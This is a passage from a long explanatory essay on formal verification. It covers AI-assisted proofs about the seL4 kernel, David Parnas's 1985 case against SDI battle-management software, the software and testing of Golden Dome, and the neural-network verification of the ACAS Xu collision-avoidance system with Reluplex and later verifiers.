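|---|---|---|---|
| Selene | GPT-4 | 340 | 27% |
| FVEL | small, trained on seL4 proofs | 1,077 | 8% |
| AutoReal | small, trained on seL4 proofs | 660 | 52% |
| Tree search | small, trained on seL4 proofs | about 2,800 | 78% |

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the AutoReal result in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, and He, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the tree search in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*. The percentages are not strictly comparable because the four sets of theorems differ and because AutoReal writes a whole proof at once, while the tree search can try thousands of steps.

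The tree search works like this:

1. The model reads what remains to be proved and suggests 128 possible next steps.
2. Isabelle tries each one. Simple rules repair some of the steps that fail, for example by replacing an invented fact with a real one that has a similar name.
3. Other tools discard results that repeat earlier ones or that have a counterexample and so cannot be proved.
4. The program continues from the results that the model's own probabilities rank highest.
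5. If the search fails, a conventional automatic prover called Sledgehammer attempts the most promising unfinished proofs.

For one theorem about adding numbers, the model proposed 8,445 steps. The third stage eliminated 44% of them as repeats and 52% of the rest as impossible, which left about 2,250.

Sledgehammer proved 40% of the theorems without any language model, so the model and the search together roughly doubled the share that automatic tools could already prove. Because seL4's proofs are public, the model might have memorized them, but the system also proved about 70% of the theorems from parts of seL4 that were absent from its training data. He and colleagues found that the system's longer proofs had little in common with the human ones, which also counts against memorization.

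But the theorems it proved were mostly the easy ones. Their human proofs contain only 36% of the lines in all the human proofs tested, and the system proved only about 20% of the theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines. He and colleagues estimate that the system would save experts 71% of their effort, based on how much of a proof it could complete when given the opening lines of a finished human proof. An expert starting a new proof does not know which opening lines will lead to a finished one, so the actual saving is probably smaller.

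Larger general-purpose models did badly on the one example that He and colleagues describe in detail. The theorem is that swapping two of the kernel's records of access rights leaves no reference to something that no longer exists, and the human proof has three steps. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro both misused seL4's main proof command, cited facts that don't exist, and still failed after several rounds of error messages. A single theorem tried on two models from 2025 is weak evidence about what models can do now. The benchmark tests also used older models. Even *PROMISE* (2026), a more recent system tested on 223 seL4 theorems, used none newer than GPT-4.1.

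People who work with newer models are much more optimistic. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* dates the change to late 2025, when models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became available in tools that let them run a proof checker and correct their own mistakes. The developers of F\*, a language for writing programs together with their proofs, report there that such agents can now write hundreds of thousands of lines of programs and proofs. The developers chose the projects themselves and have an interest in the method, and the number of lines doesn't measure how hard the proofs were. But anyone can rerun the checker on a finished proof, so such claims are easier to confirm than most claims about AI.

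### Who reads the specification

If proofs become much easier to produce, the best programs to verify will be small ones with clear boundaries. LionsOS, an operating system that Heiser's group is building on seL4, consists mostly of components with fewer than 500 lines each. One of its network drivers has 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same hardware has 4,775. Because seL4 keeps the components apart, engineers can verify them one at a time, which avoids much of the quadratic growth in effort. Changing verified code would also take less work if a model could repair the proof overnight after a programmer changes the code.

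A sceptic would say that the benchmarks leave out the hardest part. In each test, people had already written the specification, stated the theorem and worked out the supporting facts. In the original project, about 80% of the effort in the first and larger stage of the proof went into invariants, many of which the team discovered only when an attempted proof failed. Proving invariants that someone else has already found is the more routine part of the job.

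Companies also use language models to write ordinary code without proofs, and people cannot read it as fast as the models produce it. At 200 lines an hour, one reviewer would need about nine months of full-time work to read 300,000 lines. A proof would help, because the reviewer could skip the code and the proof and read only the specification. But seL4 has only 8,700 lines of C, and its abstract specification is still 4,900 lines long, in a mathematical notation that few programmers know.

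Having the same model write the specification, the code and the proof adds a further risk. One misreading of the request could make all three wrong in the same way, so they would agree with each other and the checker would find no error. CrowdStrike's validator similarly accepted a rule because both relied on the same wrong definition. The aerospace company Collins leads a project for DARPA that is developing AI agents to write specifications, code and proofs for systems based on seL4. John Hatcliff of Kansas State University, who works on the project, says that people take part in the design, check the specified properties and audit the results at set points in the process.

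The optimists are probably right about the proofs themselves, since a model can fail repeatedly at no risk and needs to succeed only once. But no program can check a specification against what people meant. An engineer reviewing a scheduler's specification would still have to notice that it allows the machine to idle forever.

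## The dispute over missile-defence software, from 1985 to Golden Dome

In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas argued that nobody knew enough about the task of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the planned US missile-defence system, to write a trustworthy specification for its software. He also argued that engineers would have no chance to correct a mistake in the specification and try again, as they can with a scheduler.

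President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in March 1983 to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Sensors and weapons, many of them in orbit, would detect and attack Soviet missiles during the few minutes when their rockets burned, the 20 to 30 minutes when the warheads coasted through space, and the last minute or so before they landed. *Battle-management* software would track the missiles, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check which targets the weapons had destroyed.

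Parnas had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft, including the Navy's A-7, and he did not object to weapons in general. The SDI organization appointed him to a panel on computing for battle management. He told the New York Times (1985) that he reached his conclusions after the panel's first meeting, and he thought scientists had a duty to tell the president and the public that they had no "technological magic" to offer. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and submitted eight short essays with his resignation, which a journal soon published together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

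### Parnas's argument

The argument starts from the fact that software, unlike most other things engineers build, is discontinuous, meaning that a small change in input can cause a large change in behaviour. The Zune's clock, for example, worked with 365 days left and with 367, but not with 366. A bridge that carries a 10-ton truck and a 12-ton truck will almost certainly carry an 11-ton truck, because a small change in the load causes a small change in the stress. Engineers can therefore test a bridge with a few loads and trust the ones in between, but they can't rely on this with software.

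Engineers cannot test every case. A program with only 100 yes-or-no variables has 2^100 possible states, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Computer chips also have huge numbers of states, but unlike most programs, they consist largely of copies of small circuits that engineers can test completely.

All this applies to any large program, and many large programs are useful. Parnas's explanation is that programming is a trial-and-error craft. Programmers test a program, correct it, release it when new faults turn up slowly enough, and correct it again when users complain. The rest of his argument is that SDI would make this process impossible:

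1. **Unknown targets.** Programmers have to make assumptions about what a missile looks like to a sensor and how it moves. The Soviet Union would keep such details secret and could change some of them on the day of the attack.
2. **No realistic test.** Even small changes to the software of a military aircraft require tests on the ground and in the air, and faults still appear in combat. Nobody could stage a nuclear attack to test SDI.
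3. **No time for repairs.** The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam programmers left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers. A nuclear war might be over in an hour.
4. **An unpredictable load.** The computers would have to finish each calculation by a strict deadline, but the number of calculations would depend on the attack. Without knowing the worst case, nobody could be sure that the computers would keep up.

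The attack would also destroy parts of the system. Engineers can build software that keeps working when parts fail, but Parnas had seen this succeed only under four conditions, none of which SDI would meet: engineers know from experience which failures to expect, failures are rare and independent, the system has spare capacity, and a missed deadline does no lasting damage.

He concluded that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software, which is a weaker claim than saying it would certainly fail. But he also wrote that he could not build the system even with unlimited resources, and that he did not expect 20 years of research to change that.

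Part of what Parnas wrote about formal proof is now out of date. The proved programs he had seen were well under 500 lines long, and he could not imagine a convincing proof of even a small portion of SDI's software. The proof of the seL4 kernel, which has 8,700 lines of C, shows that engineers could now prove some portions correct. It does not resolve his two other objections. He argued that a proof would mean little without a trustworthy specification. He also knew of no way to prove that a program would work while an enemy was destroying its hardware, and the seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works.

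### Rules that nobody can predict

One of the eight essays is about artificial intelligence, which some people hoped would solve the problem. Parnas distinguished two meanings of the term. The first is any use of computers for problems that once required human intelligence. He had seen excellent work of this kind, but it used ordinary scientific methods that suited one problem at a time. The second is a technique he called dangerous, in which programmers ask human experts for their rules of thumb and write a program that follows them.

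He objected that such programs grow by adding a rule whenever the program gets a case wrong. Suppose the first rule for recognizing a decoy is that it cools faster than a warhead. A decoy with a heater gets past it, so the programmers add a rule about heaters, and then an exception for warheads that happen to look heated. Each addition corrects one case but may change the result in others. With 20 rules, any of which may or may not apply, there are more than a million combinations, and the programmers have looked only at those that caused trouble. So nobody can predict when the program will fail. Parnas trusted such programs even less than badly organized conventional ones.

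The one success that everyone cited for expert systems, programs that imitate human experts, was a program that configured VAX computers. Parnas had read that it had become a nightmare to maintain. He also doubted that an expert system could work for SDI, because it would need human experts to imitate and he doubted that anyone could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight.

A modern learned component gets its behavior from data, so the lack of human experts matters less. But the lack of data may matter just as much, since nobody can record a decoy that an enemy has not yet shown. Parnas's main objection also partly applies, because training corrects a model on the examples it gets wrong, and engineers can't tell from this alone what the model will do on other inputs. But his essay was about hand-written rules, and whether engineers can check a learned component by other means depends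 on the component.

### The panel's reply

The panel, the Eastport Study Group, continued without Parnas and published its *Summer Study 1985* in December 1985. The report thanked him for his help and concluded that the software was feasible. Parnas had complained that no member of the panel had ever built battle-management software and that all of them would profit if SDI continued. The panel nevertheless found none of the system designs it had seen adequate, because SDI's contractors had chosen the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as something to add later.

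The panel also agreed with Parnas that a full-scale test was impossible, that the software would contain errors, and that no breakthrough would produce ten million lines of error-free code. It did not expect artificial intelligence, formal proof or automatic programming to be enough. It proposed changing the design so that the software had less to do.

The contractors had assumed a tightly coordinated system that kept a central record of every object in the sky. The panel preferred small *battle groups* of satellites, each able to fight on its own:

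- Within a group, satellites a few hundred kilometers apart would share detailed sensor data, perhaps a hundred times a second.
- The group would send a summary to higher levels about once a second.
- Commanders would decide whether to release weapons, but the groups would choose their own targets.

This is sensible because a satellite whose weapon has a range of 2,000 kilometers covers only about 2.5% of the Earth's surface and has no immediate use for details from elsewhere.

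The drawback is that two satellites may shoot at the same missile. In the panel's preliminary simulations, this led to about 20% more shots during the first stage of an attack. The simulated satellites must have chosen targets fairly well from their own sensor data, because if 100 satellites each picked one of 100 missiles at random, about 37 missiles would not be shot at.

In return, engineers could test one group and infer how the whole system would perform. The panel compared this to how the Air Force judges its nuclear missiles. If 16 of 20 test missiles hit their targets, planners expect about 80% of the force to do so in a war, because one missile's malfunction does not normally cause another's.

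### Where the reply works and where it doesn't

Small independent groups would have been easier to build than one large coordinated program, and an error in one group would have been less likely to spread to the rest. But the reliability of the whole system can be inferred from that of one group only if the groups fail independently. Suppose that there are 100 groups, each with a 1% chance of failing in a battle. If they fail independently, the chance that more than ten fail is less than one in 100 million. If every failure instead comes from a shared fault that the same attack triggers in all the groups, there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail. On average one group fails in either case, so testing groups individually would not distinguish the two.

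The panel's remedy was to have different companies build different battle groups. It knew that this might not be enough, and asked for research on whether separate programmers tend to make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson's experiment, published the following year, showed that they do. Their programmers all worked from the same specification. The battle groups would likewise all have relied on the same intelligence about Soviet decoys, so a new decoy could have fooled every group.

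The comparison with nuclear missiles is also weak because SDI's targets would have been designed to defeat the system. A nuclear missile's target does not try to avoid it, so firing at a fixed point on a range is a reasonably realistic test. The panel also wanted to keep some coordination while the warheads coasted through space, to stop too many from reaching one area, and it admitted that only simulation could test that part of the software.

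Other supporters also relied on simulation. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the SDI organization had budgeted $462 million for one year's work on a National Test-Bed, which an Air Force colonel called "the wind tunnel for SDI". Unlike a wind tunnel, where real air can behave in ways engineers don't understand, a simulated attack contains only what its programmers thought of. Dr. Latham, a Pentagon official, was less confident. In the magazine's *Fast Track For C3I*, he called a test of one weapon against one target "meaningless" and asked how anyone could test many against many.

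In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported a significant probability that software problems would make the missile-defence system fail catastrophically. It also thought Soviet jamming could easily cut its communications. *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, a defence of the program from the conservative Heritage Foundation, rejected both findings. The United States never built the system, so nobody can check who was right.

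Parnas's premises do not all depend on the same thing, though, and some could be false of a different missile defense:

| Premise | What makes it true | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Software is discontinuous | the nature of software | very simple programs, or proofs of small parts |
| The targets are unknown | an enemy who keeps secrets and adapts | a weaker enemy with familiar missiles |
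| No realistic test is possible | the scale of a nuclear attack | smaller attacks, which a test can imitate |
| There is no time for repairs | a war that lasts about an hour | repeated attacks with days or months between them |
| The load is unpredictable | an attack of unknown size | a limited attack and plenty of spare computing power |

The two sides also had different standards of success. Parnas took Reagan at his word and asked whether the country could rely on the system. The panel did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect. It wanted a defense good enough that a Soviet planner could not count on an attack succeeding. A defense that stopped 90% of 10,000 warheads would let 1,000 through, which would be a disaster by Reagan's standard and possibly a success by the panel's. Parnas has the better argument about the defense Reagan promised. His case against the panel's more modest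 version is weaker, but his point about unknown targets still applies, because a single successful decoy could reduce the interception rate to well below 90%.

### Golden Dome's software

Since 2004, the United States has had a single layer of ground-based interceptors against long-range missiles, which the Pentagon designed for a small attack by North Korea. Golden Dome, which President Trump ordered in January 2025, is supposed to add several more layers, some of them in space, and to stop cruise missiles, drones and maneuvering hypersonic missiles as well as ballistic ones. General Michael Guetlein, who directs it, told senators in April 2026 that he expected an operational capability by the summer of 2028 and a total cost of $183 billion by the 2030s (Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026)). Some independent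 cost estimates exceed a trillion dollars.

The Pentagon has not published Golden Dome's design, but officials have outlined its software. It will build on a program called C2BMC, which already connects Patriot batteries, Navy ships and other defenses, so that one can fire at a missile that only another's radar can detect. Collins (2026), the general who runs the Missile Defense Agency, told Congress that the agency was adding machine learning to the whole sequence from detecting a missile to shooting it down. The aim is to choose weapons and allocate interceptors better, especially against large raids that arrive in waves. Guetlein wants to use AI to combine data from more sensors and so make aiming more accurate.

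Guetlein's plan goes against the Eastport panel's advice in one important way, because he wants to network and automate defenses at home. He explained that American defenses overseas have to work independently, in case they lose contact with everything else, but that those at home do not. Networking them should make better use of expensive interceptors, but it gives up some of the independence that would make the parts easy to test separately, a trade that the panel had warned SDI's managers against. His deputy, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, describes the design as "disaggregated", and Guetlein says that he can replace any component that arrives late. But components that are easy to replace can't necessarily fight alone. A better test of independence would be whether a Patriot battery that lost the network could still defend its area with its own radar, as it can now.

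Guetlein also told the senators that the greatest challenge was organizational, not technical. The Eastport panel had called battle management the most important technical problem in strategic defense.

Some of Parnas's premises are weaker for Golden Dome than they were for SDI. Officials say that Golden Dome will defend against accidental, unauthorized, rogue and coercive attacks, and against attempts to destroy the country's leadership. These could be much smaller than an all-out Soviet strike. Parts of the system have also been used repeatedly in combat, which has allowed the trial and error that Parnas said SDI would never have. In April 2024 Iran fired more than 100 ballistic missiles, 30 cruise missiles and over 150 drones at Israel, and it attacked again that October, in June 2025 and in March 2026. Collins reports that developers have released several new versions of the software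 for THAAD, an Army system that intercepts missiles at high altitude, to help forces in these conflicts.

Collins also says that the network has performed exactly as intended. That claim deserves some caution because it comes from the agency that developed much of the network, and because the Army later lowered its first estimate of Patriot's success in 1991. The attacks were also not nuclear, so a missile that got through might destroy a building but not a city.

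The premise that the targets are unknown is as well supported as ever. Collins told Congress that the United States must assume every enemy missile can maneuver throughout its flight, and he expects threats that nobody has anticipated. According to Guetlein, China has between several hundred and tens of thousands of weapons of each relevant type.

### How the Pentagon is testing it

The Missile Defense Agency plans to test at least once a quarter, combining flight tests, ground tests and simulated cyberattacks, and to check each software change in these tests. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) describes the first two large tests, one of which took place in June at White Sands in New Mexico. Gibson said the tests covered the software and new links between sensors and weapons, over longer distances than in any earlier test. Guetlein called the results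 very promising but gave few details.

Gibson wants the tests to show where the system fails, as Fletcher's group recommended for the Minuteman in 1961. But at one large test a quarter, the schedule allows only nine from June 2026 to June 2028. By the arithmetic of failure-free testing, nine perfect results would rule out only a failure rate above 40% per test, with 99% confidence. The actual evidence would be somewhat stronger because each test can include several interceptions and engineers will run many simulations, though changes to the software between tests would weaken it somewhat.

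Even this schedule needs funding from Congress. Defense One's *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* (2026) reports that about 97% of the $17.5 billion the administration requested for 2027 depends on a separate budget bill, which can pass without the opposition's votes. It also reports that Guetlein warned in August that the program was in danger without the bill.

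The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, has reviewed some of the parts. In January 2026 it said the Space Development Agency should be more realistic about the risks of its planned network of missile-tracking satellites. The agency disagreed with many of the details but promised to work through the recommendations, according to Breaking Defense (2026). In a separate review of how the Pentagon tests weapons, GAO made 13 recommendations, including involving testers when officials first plan how to buy a weapon and asking users for their views throughout. Ding criticised how the Army bought Patriot on much the same grounds. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations.

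### Rules for autonomous weapons and nuclear decisions

The Pentagon's general rules for weapons that select and attack targets on their own are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it reissued in January 2023. The directive does not ban such weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it sets several conditions for verification and testing:

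- Developers must verify and validate the hardware and software rigorously, and test the weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures.
- The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator.
- After a change to the weapon, testers must check that its safety features still work. This includes changes that result from machine learning.
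- Senior officials must approve most fully autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

The first condition is close to what Parnas thought nobody could do for SDI. The directive sets no maximum failure rate, so officials have to judge how much testing is enough. It also exempts some weapons from the senior review, such as supervised systems that protect a base or a ship from a sudden attack. This exemption covers weapons like Patriot, but it is much less clear that a network defending a whole country counts as local defense.

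In 2022 the United States, Britain and France each promised to keep people in control of every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control of the decision itself. These are political commitments, and no inspector checks whether the governments keep them.

The 2022 promise is the stronger one because the word "informing" seems to cover the software that worried Borning, which merges many sensors' reports into one picture of an attack. Golden Dome's interceptors are not nuclear weapons, but its sensors could contribute to that picture. Their independent evidence could make a false alarm less likely, as long as officers can still see what each sensor reported.

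## The neural network in an aircraft collision-avoidance system

Outsiders cannot examine the machine learning in Golden Dome, but since 2017 they have been able to study a much smaller learned component in ACAS Xu, a system that tells a drone which way to turn when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS Xu originally looked up its advice in a large table, and researchers then trained neural networks to do the same job. Comparing the table with the networks shows fairly precisely what becomes harder to check when a learned component replaces a table.

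### A table too large for the aircraft

No programmer wrote ACAS Xu's advice line by line. Engineers described how aircraft move and how undesirable collisions and needless alerts are, and a computer calculated the best advice for each situation. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe a situation with seven numbers:

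- the distance to the other aircraft, known as the intruder
- the direction of the intruder
- the intruder's heading
- the drone's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height
- the previous advice

The system can give five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The table scores each of these in 120 million situations, and the resulting 600 million numbers take up more than 2 gigabytes. That was already 180 times smaller than the original, but certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, and a version for the older ones had to be under about 120 megabytes.

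A *neural network* can approximate such a table with far fewer numbers. It consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed numbers called *weights*, adds the results and a constant, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. Training adjusts the weights and constants, together called *parameters*, until the network's scores are close to the table's.

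Julian and colleagues first trained one large network, which needed only 2.4 megabytes. Its advice differed from the table's in about 2% of the situations (2.4 million). Decision trees, a simpler method, differed in more than 6% even at 100 megabytes. But running the large network took fifty times as long as looking up the table, and the system may have to deal with 30 intruder aircraft within a second.

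The solution was to train 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine values of the time until separation is lost and five values of the previous advice. Only one network has to run in a given situation. It takes the other five numbers as inputs and outputs a score for each of the five possible pieces of advice. In the version that researchers have studied most, the system gives the advice with the lowest score, and each network has six layers of 50 units. That makes 13,305 parameters per network and about 600,000 in total.

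In simulations, the first set of small networks led to 25% more near-collisions than the table. After two changes to the training, the rates were nearly the same, at 1.45 per 10,000 encounters for the networks and 1.47 for the table. The networks reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often than the table did. These figures come from ten million simulated encounters, but a network accepts any distance, angle and speed within its range, and no simulation can try them all.

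### Two units, four cases

A proof would have to cover every input. A network with just two units shows why this is difficult:

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

Suppose that x can be anything from −1 to 2 and that an output above 1.5 would be dangerous. The quickest method is to track the lowest and highest value at each step. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1, so the difference lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This range is correct but too wide to rule out a dangerous output. It allows the first unit to be at its highest while the second is at its lowest, which can't happen here because both units receive the same x.

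The exact method considers separately whether each unit is on (passing on a positive total) or off:

| Range of x | First unit | Second unit | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | off, 0 | off, 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | on, x | off, 0 | x, so from 0 to 1 |
| 1 to 2 | on, x | on, x − 1 | 1 |

The fourth combination, with the first unit off and the second on, is impossible because x would have to be both below 0 and above 1. The output's true range is therefore 0 to 1, so it is never dangerous.

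Within each case the network is a straight-line formula, which is easy to check. But each additional unit can double the number of cases. Two units allow 4 cases, ten allow 1,024, and the 300 units of one ACAS Xu network allow up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. Checking them all at a billion per second would take more than 10^73 years.

Ordinary programs have the same problem, as Parnas pointed out, but programmers know what each part of a program is for, which let the seL4 team find invariants that held in every case. Nobody designed the individual units of a neural network, so nobody can supply such invariants for them.

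### Is there a shortcut?

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that no method is likely to quickly determine, for every network, whether any permitted input leads to a forbidden output. A suggested input is easy to check by running the network, but finding one that leads to a forbidden output can be as hard as solving a well-known type of logic puzzle.

The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A or B or C", each with three alternatives. The solver has to choose which letters are true so that every condition holds. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. A single unit can then check a condition:

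y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (A + B + C))

If all three letters are false, y is 1 − 1 = 0. If at least one is true, y is 1 − 0 = 1. The y values for n conditions add up to n only if all the conditions hold. So a quick method for finding out whether this network can output n would also quickly show whether the puzzle has a solution. Problems of this type are *NP-complete*, and most computer scientists believe that no method solves all of them quickly.

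This result is about the worst case, and networks that engineers actually use may be much easier. Katz and colleagues wrote a program, also called Reluplex, that tries to avoid most of the cases:

1. It starts from the opposite of the desired property and looks for an input that breaks it.
2. It treats each unit's total and its output as two separate numbers, which may temporarily disagree.
3. It repairs the disagreements one at a time with the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear equations and limits.
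4. As it works, it narrows the range of each number. If a unit's total can no longer be negative, the unit must be on, and the program doesn't have to consider the other case.
5. It splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times without success.
6. If every remaining case leads to a contradiction, no input breaks the property.

In the two-unit example, step 4 would remove the impossible fourth case. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10% of the units often settled all the others.

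### Ten properties

Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and others on only one:

| | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | For a distant and much slower intruder, the "clear of conflict" score stays below a set limit | proved for 41 networks, out of time on 4 |
| 2 | In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
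| 3 | With an intruder straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | proved for 42 networks |
| 4 | The same with a slower intruder straight ahead and moving away | proved for 42 networks |
| 5 | With an intruder close by on the left, the advice is "strong right" | proved |
| 6 | With an intruder far enough away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | proved |
| 7 | With a large difference in height, the advice is never a strong turn | out of time |
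| 8 | With a large difference in height and previous advice of "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | false |
| 9 | With an intruder close by, the advice can change from "weak right" to "strong left" | proved |
| 10 | With a distant intruder, the advice is "clear of conflict" | proved |

Checking Property 1 took four and a half days of computing and 1.5 million splits, a tiny fraction of 2^300.

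Property 8 failed because of a real fault in the network. Reluplex found an input for which the network disagreed with the table, and signs of the problem had already appeared in simulations. Katz and colleagues planned to correct it by retraining the network. A mistake in ordinary code can usually be fixed by changing a few lines and rechecking whatever depends on them. Retraining can change all 13,305 parameters, so every proof about the old network has to be redone.

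Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers decided that the behavior was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, so that an aircraft doesn't keep changing direction, and this can give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. The check was still useful because it showed that the mistake was in the property.

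The proofs also cover less than the table might suggest. Property 3 applies only when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and approaching almost exactly head-on, and both aircraft are flying fast. Together, these conditions cover about one part in 40 million of the range of inputs a network accepts. Such encounters are much more important than that fraction implies, but a proof about them does not cover an intruder at 1,900 feet. Property 7 covered every input to its network, but Reluplex ran out of time before proving or disproving it.

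None of the ten properties rules out a collision, because each concerns a single piece of advice, and a collision depends on a series of advice and on how both aircraft respond to it. Katz and colleagues left the question of whether the aircraft could collide for later work.

### A correct proof and a wrong answer

Reluplex treats a network as a formula in exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers. Take a network with one unit:

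g(x) = max(0, x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000

In exact arithmetic, g(3) is 3, and it is easy to prove that it is above 2. Many networks run in 32-bit arithmetic, where the representable numbers around 100 million are 8 apart. The computer therefore rounds 100,000,003 to 100,000,000 and returns 0.

Trained networks rarely have such extreme weights, so their rounding errors are usually tiny. These errors matter when two scores are almost equal, and somebody can search for inputs where this happens. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found such inputs for a network that a verification program had declared *robust*, meaning that no small change to certain inputs would change the network's answer. The inputs proved the program wrong. Their attack needed a specially altered starting image, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reported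 misclassified images within the supposedly safe distance of unaltered test images.

The verification programs also round their calculations. Reluplex measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it if necessary, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct result.

One remedy is to prove that the best score differs from the next best by more than the largest possible rounding error. This requires a limit on that error for the computer that will run the network, because different machines may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different totals. PyRAT, a French verification program, takes rounding into account when it runs on an ordinary processor. Research on the problem continues, for example in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026). The problem is less fundamental than the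 others in this section, because engineers know its cause and can allow for it with some loss of speed.

### How large a network can anyone verify?

Programs that verify networks have improved greatly since Reluplex. They compete every year on a common set of problems, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from July 2026. The ACAS Xu problems now consist of 186 combinations of a network and a property, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three programs solved all of them, including property 7, and found that the property held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

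The overall winner was α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois. It starts with bounds that are quick to compute, like those in the two-unit example, and then tightens them. It splits cases only where it has to, and it handles many cases at once on a graphics processor.

| Networks | Parameters in each | Problems that α,β-CROWN solved |
|---|---|---|
| Filters for sentences sent to chatbots | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
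| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16, an older image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

Size is not the only thing that affects how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its verification problems allowed only one pixel to change. The transformers are much smaller but were harder to verify because their units do more complicated arithmetic. They belong to the same family as today's language models, though their designers had cut them down to two or three layers to make verification possible.

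Current language models are far larger. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, some 7,000 times as many as VGGNet-16 and 75 million times as many as one ACAS Xu network. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their leading models.

The sentence filters were the closest the competition came to verifying a chatbot. One of them is supposed to recognize when a user is asking whether the chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small filter that takes this list as input. α,β-CROWN found that the filters violated 662 of the 1,080 properties.

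The proofs for image classifiers typically show only that small changes to one particular image will not change the network's answer, which may already be wrong. The two vision transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Training a network to be provably robust can also make it less accurate. In one set of classifiers from the competition, accuracy fell from about 84% to 57% when the designers trained them to withstand changes four times as large.

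The verification programs also have faults. Eight of the thirteen entrants gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required evidence, including one from α,β-CROWN. Another program, ACT, reported that the property held in all 200 of the transformer problems. This may be a real advance or a fault in ACT, which gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. The results don't show which, because the rules require an example when a program reports that a property fails but no evidence when it reports that one holds. seL4's proof is easier to trust because a small, separate program can recheck every step. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require checkable proofs from the competitors too.

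Vibecheck, the program in second place, solved 3,108 of the 3,373 main problems, while the winner solved 3,164. Two researchers produced Vibecheck in two months, mostly with the language model Claude Opus 4.8. AI is therefore helping to verify neural networks, as it is helping to write proofs about ordinary code, although the networks Vibecheck can verify are tiny compared with Claude Opus 4.8.

### Three different difficulties

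Three difficulties in verifying neural networks apply to ACAS Xu to very different degrees. People often conflate them when they say that such networks are impossible to verify because they are "black boxes".

ACAS Xu has an unusually detailed specification, because the table gives the intended advice in 120 million situations, but it is still incomplete. The table doesn't define the advice for situations between these, and the network's smoother advice was sometimes better than the table's. For a network that recognizes pedestrians, nobody can write down which of all possible images contain one. Engineers use a learned component for such a task because they can't state the rules, and a faster verification program would not supply them.

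Researchers have made the most progress on the difficulty that Reluplex addressed, which is that there are too many cases. Some problems that took days in 2017 now take less than two minutes. The NP-completeness result means that some networks will always be hard, but engineers can choose a design or training method that produces easier ones.

An engineer who finds that the network advises a bad turn can't trace the advice to a single weight, because every output depends on thousands of weights. The table's 600 million numbers aren't much easier to read, but engineers can trace an entry back to the penalties and assumptions used to calculate it, and they can correct it without affecting the rest. Retraining the network to correct one piece of advice may change others.

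A network proven never to give dangerous advice is safe even if nobody understands it, so the missing reasons matter less. But the proof requires a specification of what counts as dangerous advice. ACAS Xu is a favorable case because people can largely write one. For systems with broader tasks, the missing specification is the most serious of the three difficulties, because it limits what even a perfect verification program could prove.

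### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof to much more capable systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Clark Barrett, one of Reluplex's authors, propose that a system should come with three things:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable
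- a *verifier*, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, as long as the world model is right

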